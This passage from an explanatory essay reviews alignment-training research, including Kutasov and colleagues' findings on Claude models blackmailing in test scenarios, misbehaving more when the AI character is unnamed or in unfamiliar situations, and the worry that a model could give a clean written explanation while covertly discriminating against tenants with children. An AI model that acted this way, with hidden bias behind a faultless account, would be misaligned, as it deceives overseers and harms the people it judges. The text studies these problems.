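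Kutasov and colleagues suspect something similar in Claude. They propose that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned about AI characters from its original training text, including science fiction. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the hiring model works the same way, rewritten advice would cover up its old association between mothers and unreliability in familiar cases but leave it available in unfamiliar ones.

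### How far the effect spreads

Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This doesn't contradict the difficult-advice result, because Lindsey describes what often happens and Kutasov and colleagues highlighted their best case. They tried many datasets and chose the one that worked best, judged partly by its score on the tests they report. Choosing it that way could have inflated the result, but the difficult-advice model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated assessment, which is some evidence against this. The failures Kutasov and colleagues report also support Lindsey's point. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed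 anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the tests.

Research on training with documents has also had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind reports that documents followed by example conversations gave Gemini 3 Flash traits that persisted outside the training situations. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and other work in which they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found differences in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions about AI misbehaviour, but they were smaller than an earlier study had reported.

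A model's hidden states may help show when its training has been too narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's hidden states strongly enough that researchers could identify the subject. If a developer trained a model only on rewritten hiring advice and found hiring-related traces throughout its processing, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the subject more than the principle.

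Written explanations may become less useful for this purpose. Lindsey notes that a recent Claude model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Training on revised answers rewards the text of an explanation, so a model with that ability could learn to give the landlord a faultless account of both tenants while still marking one of them down for having small children.
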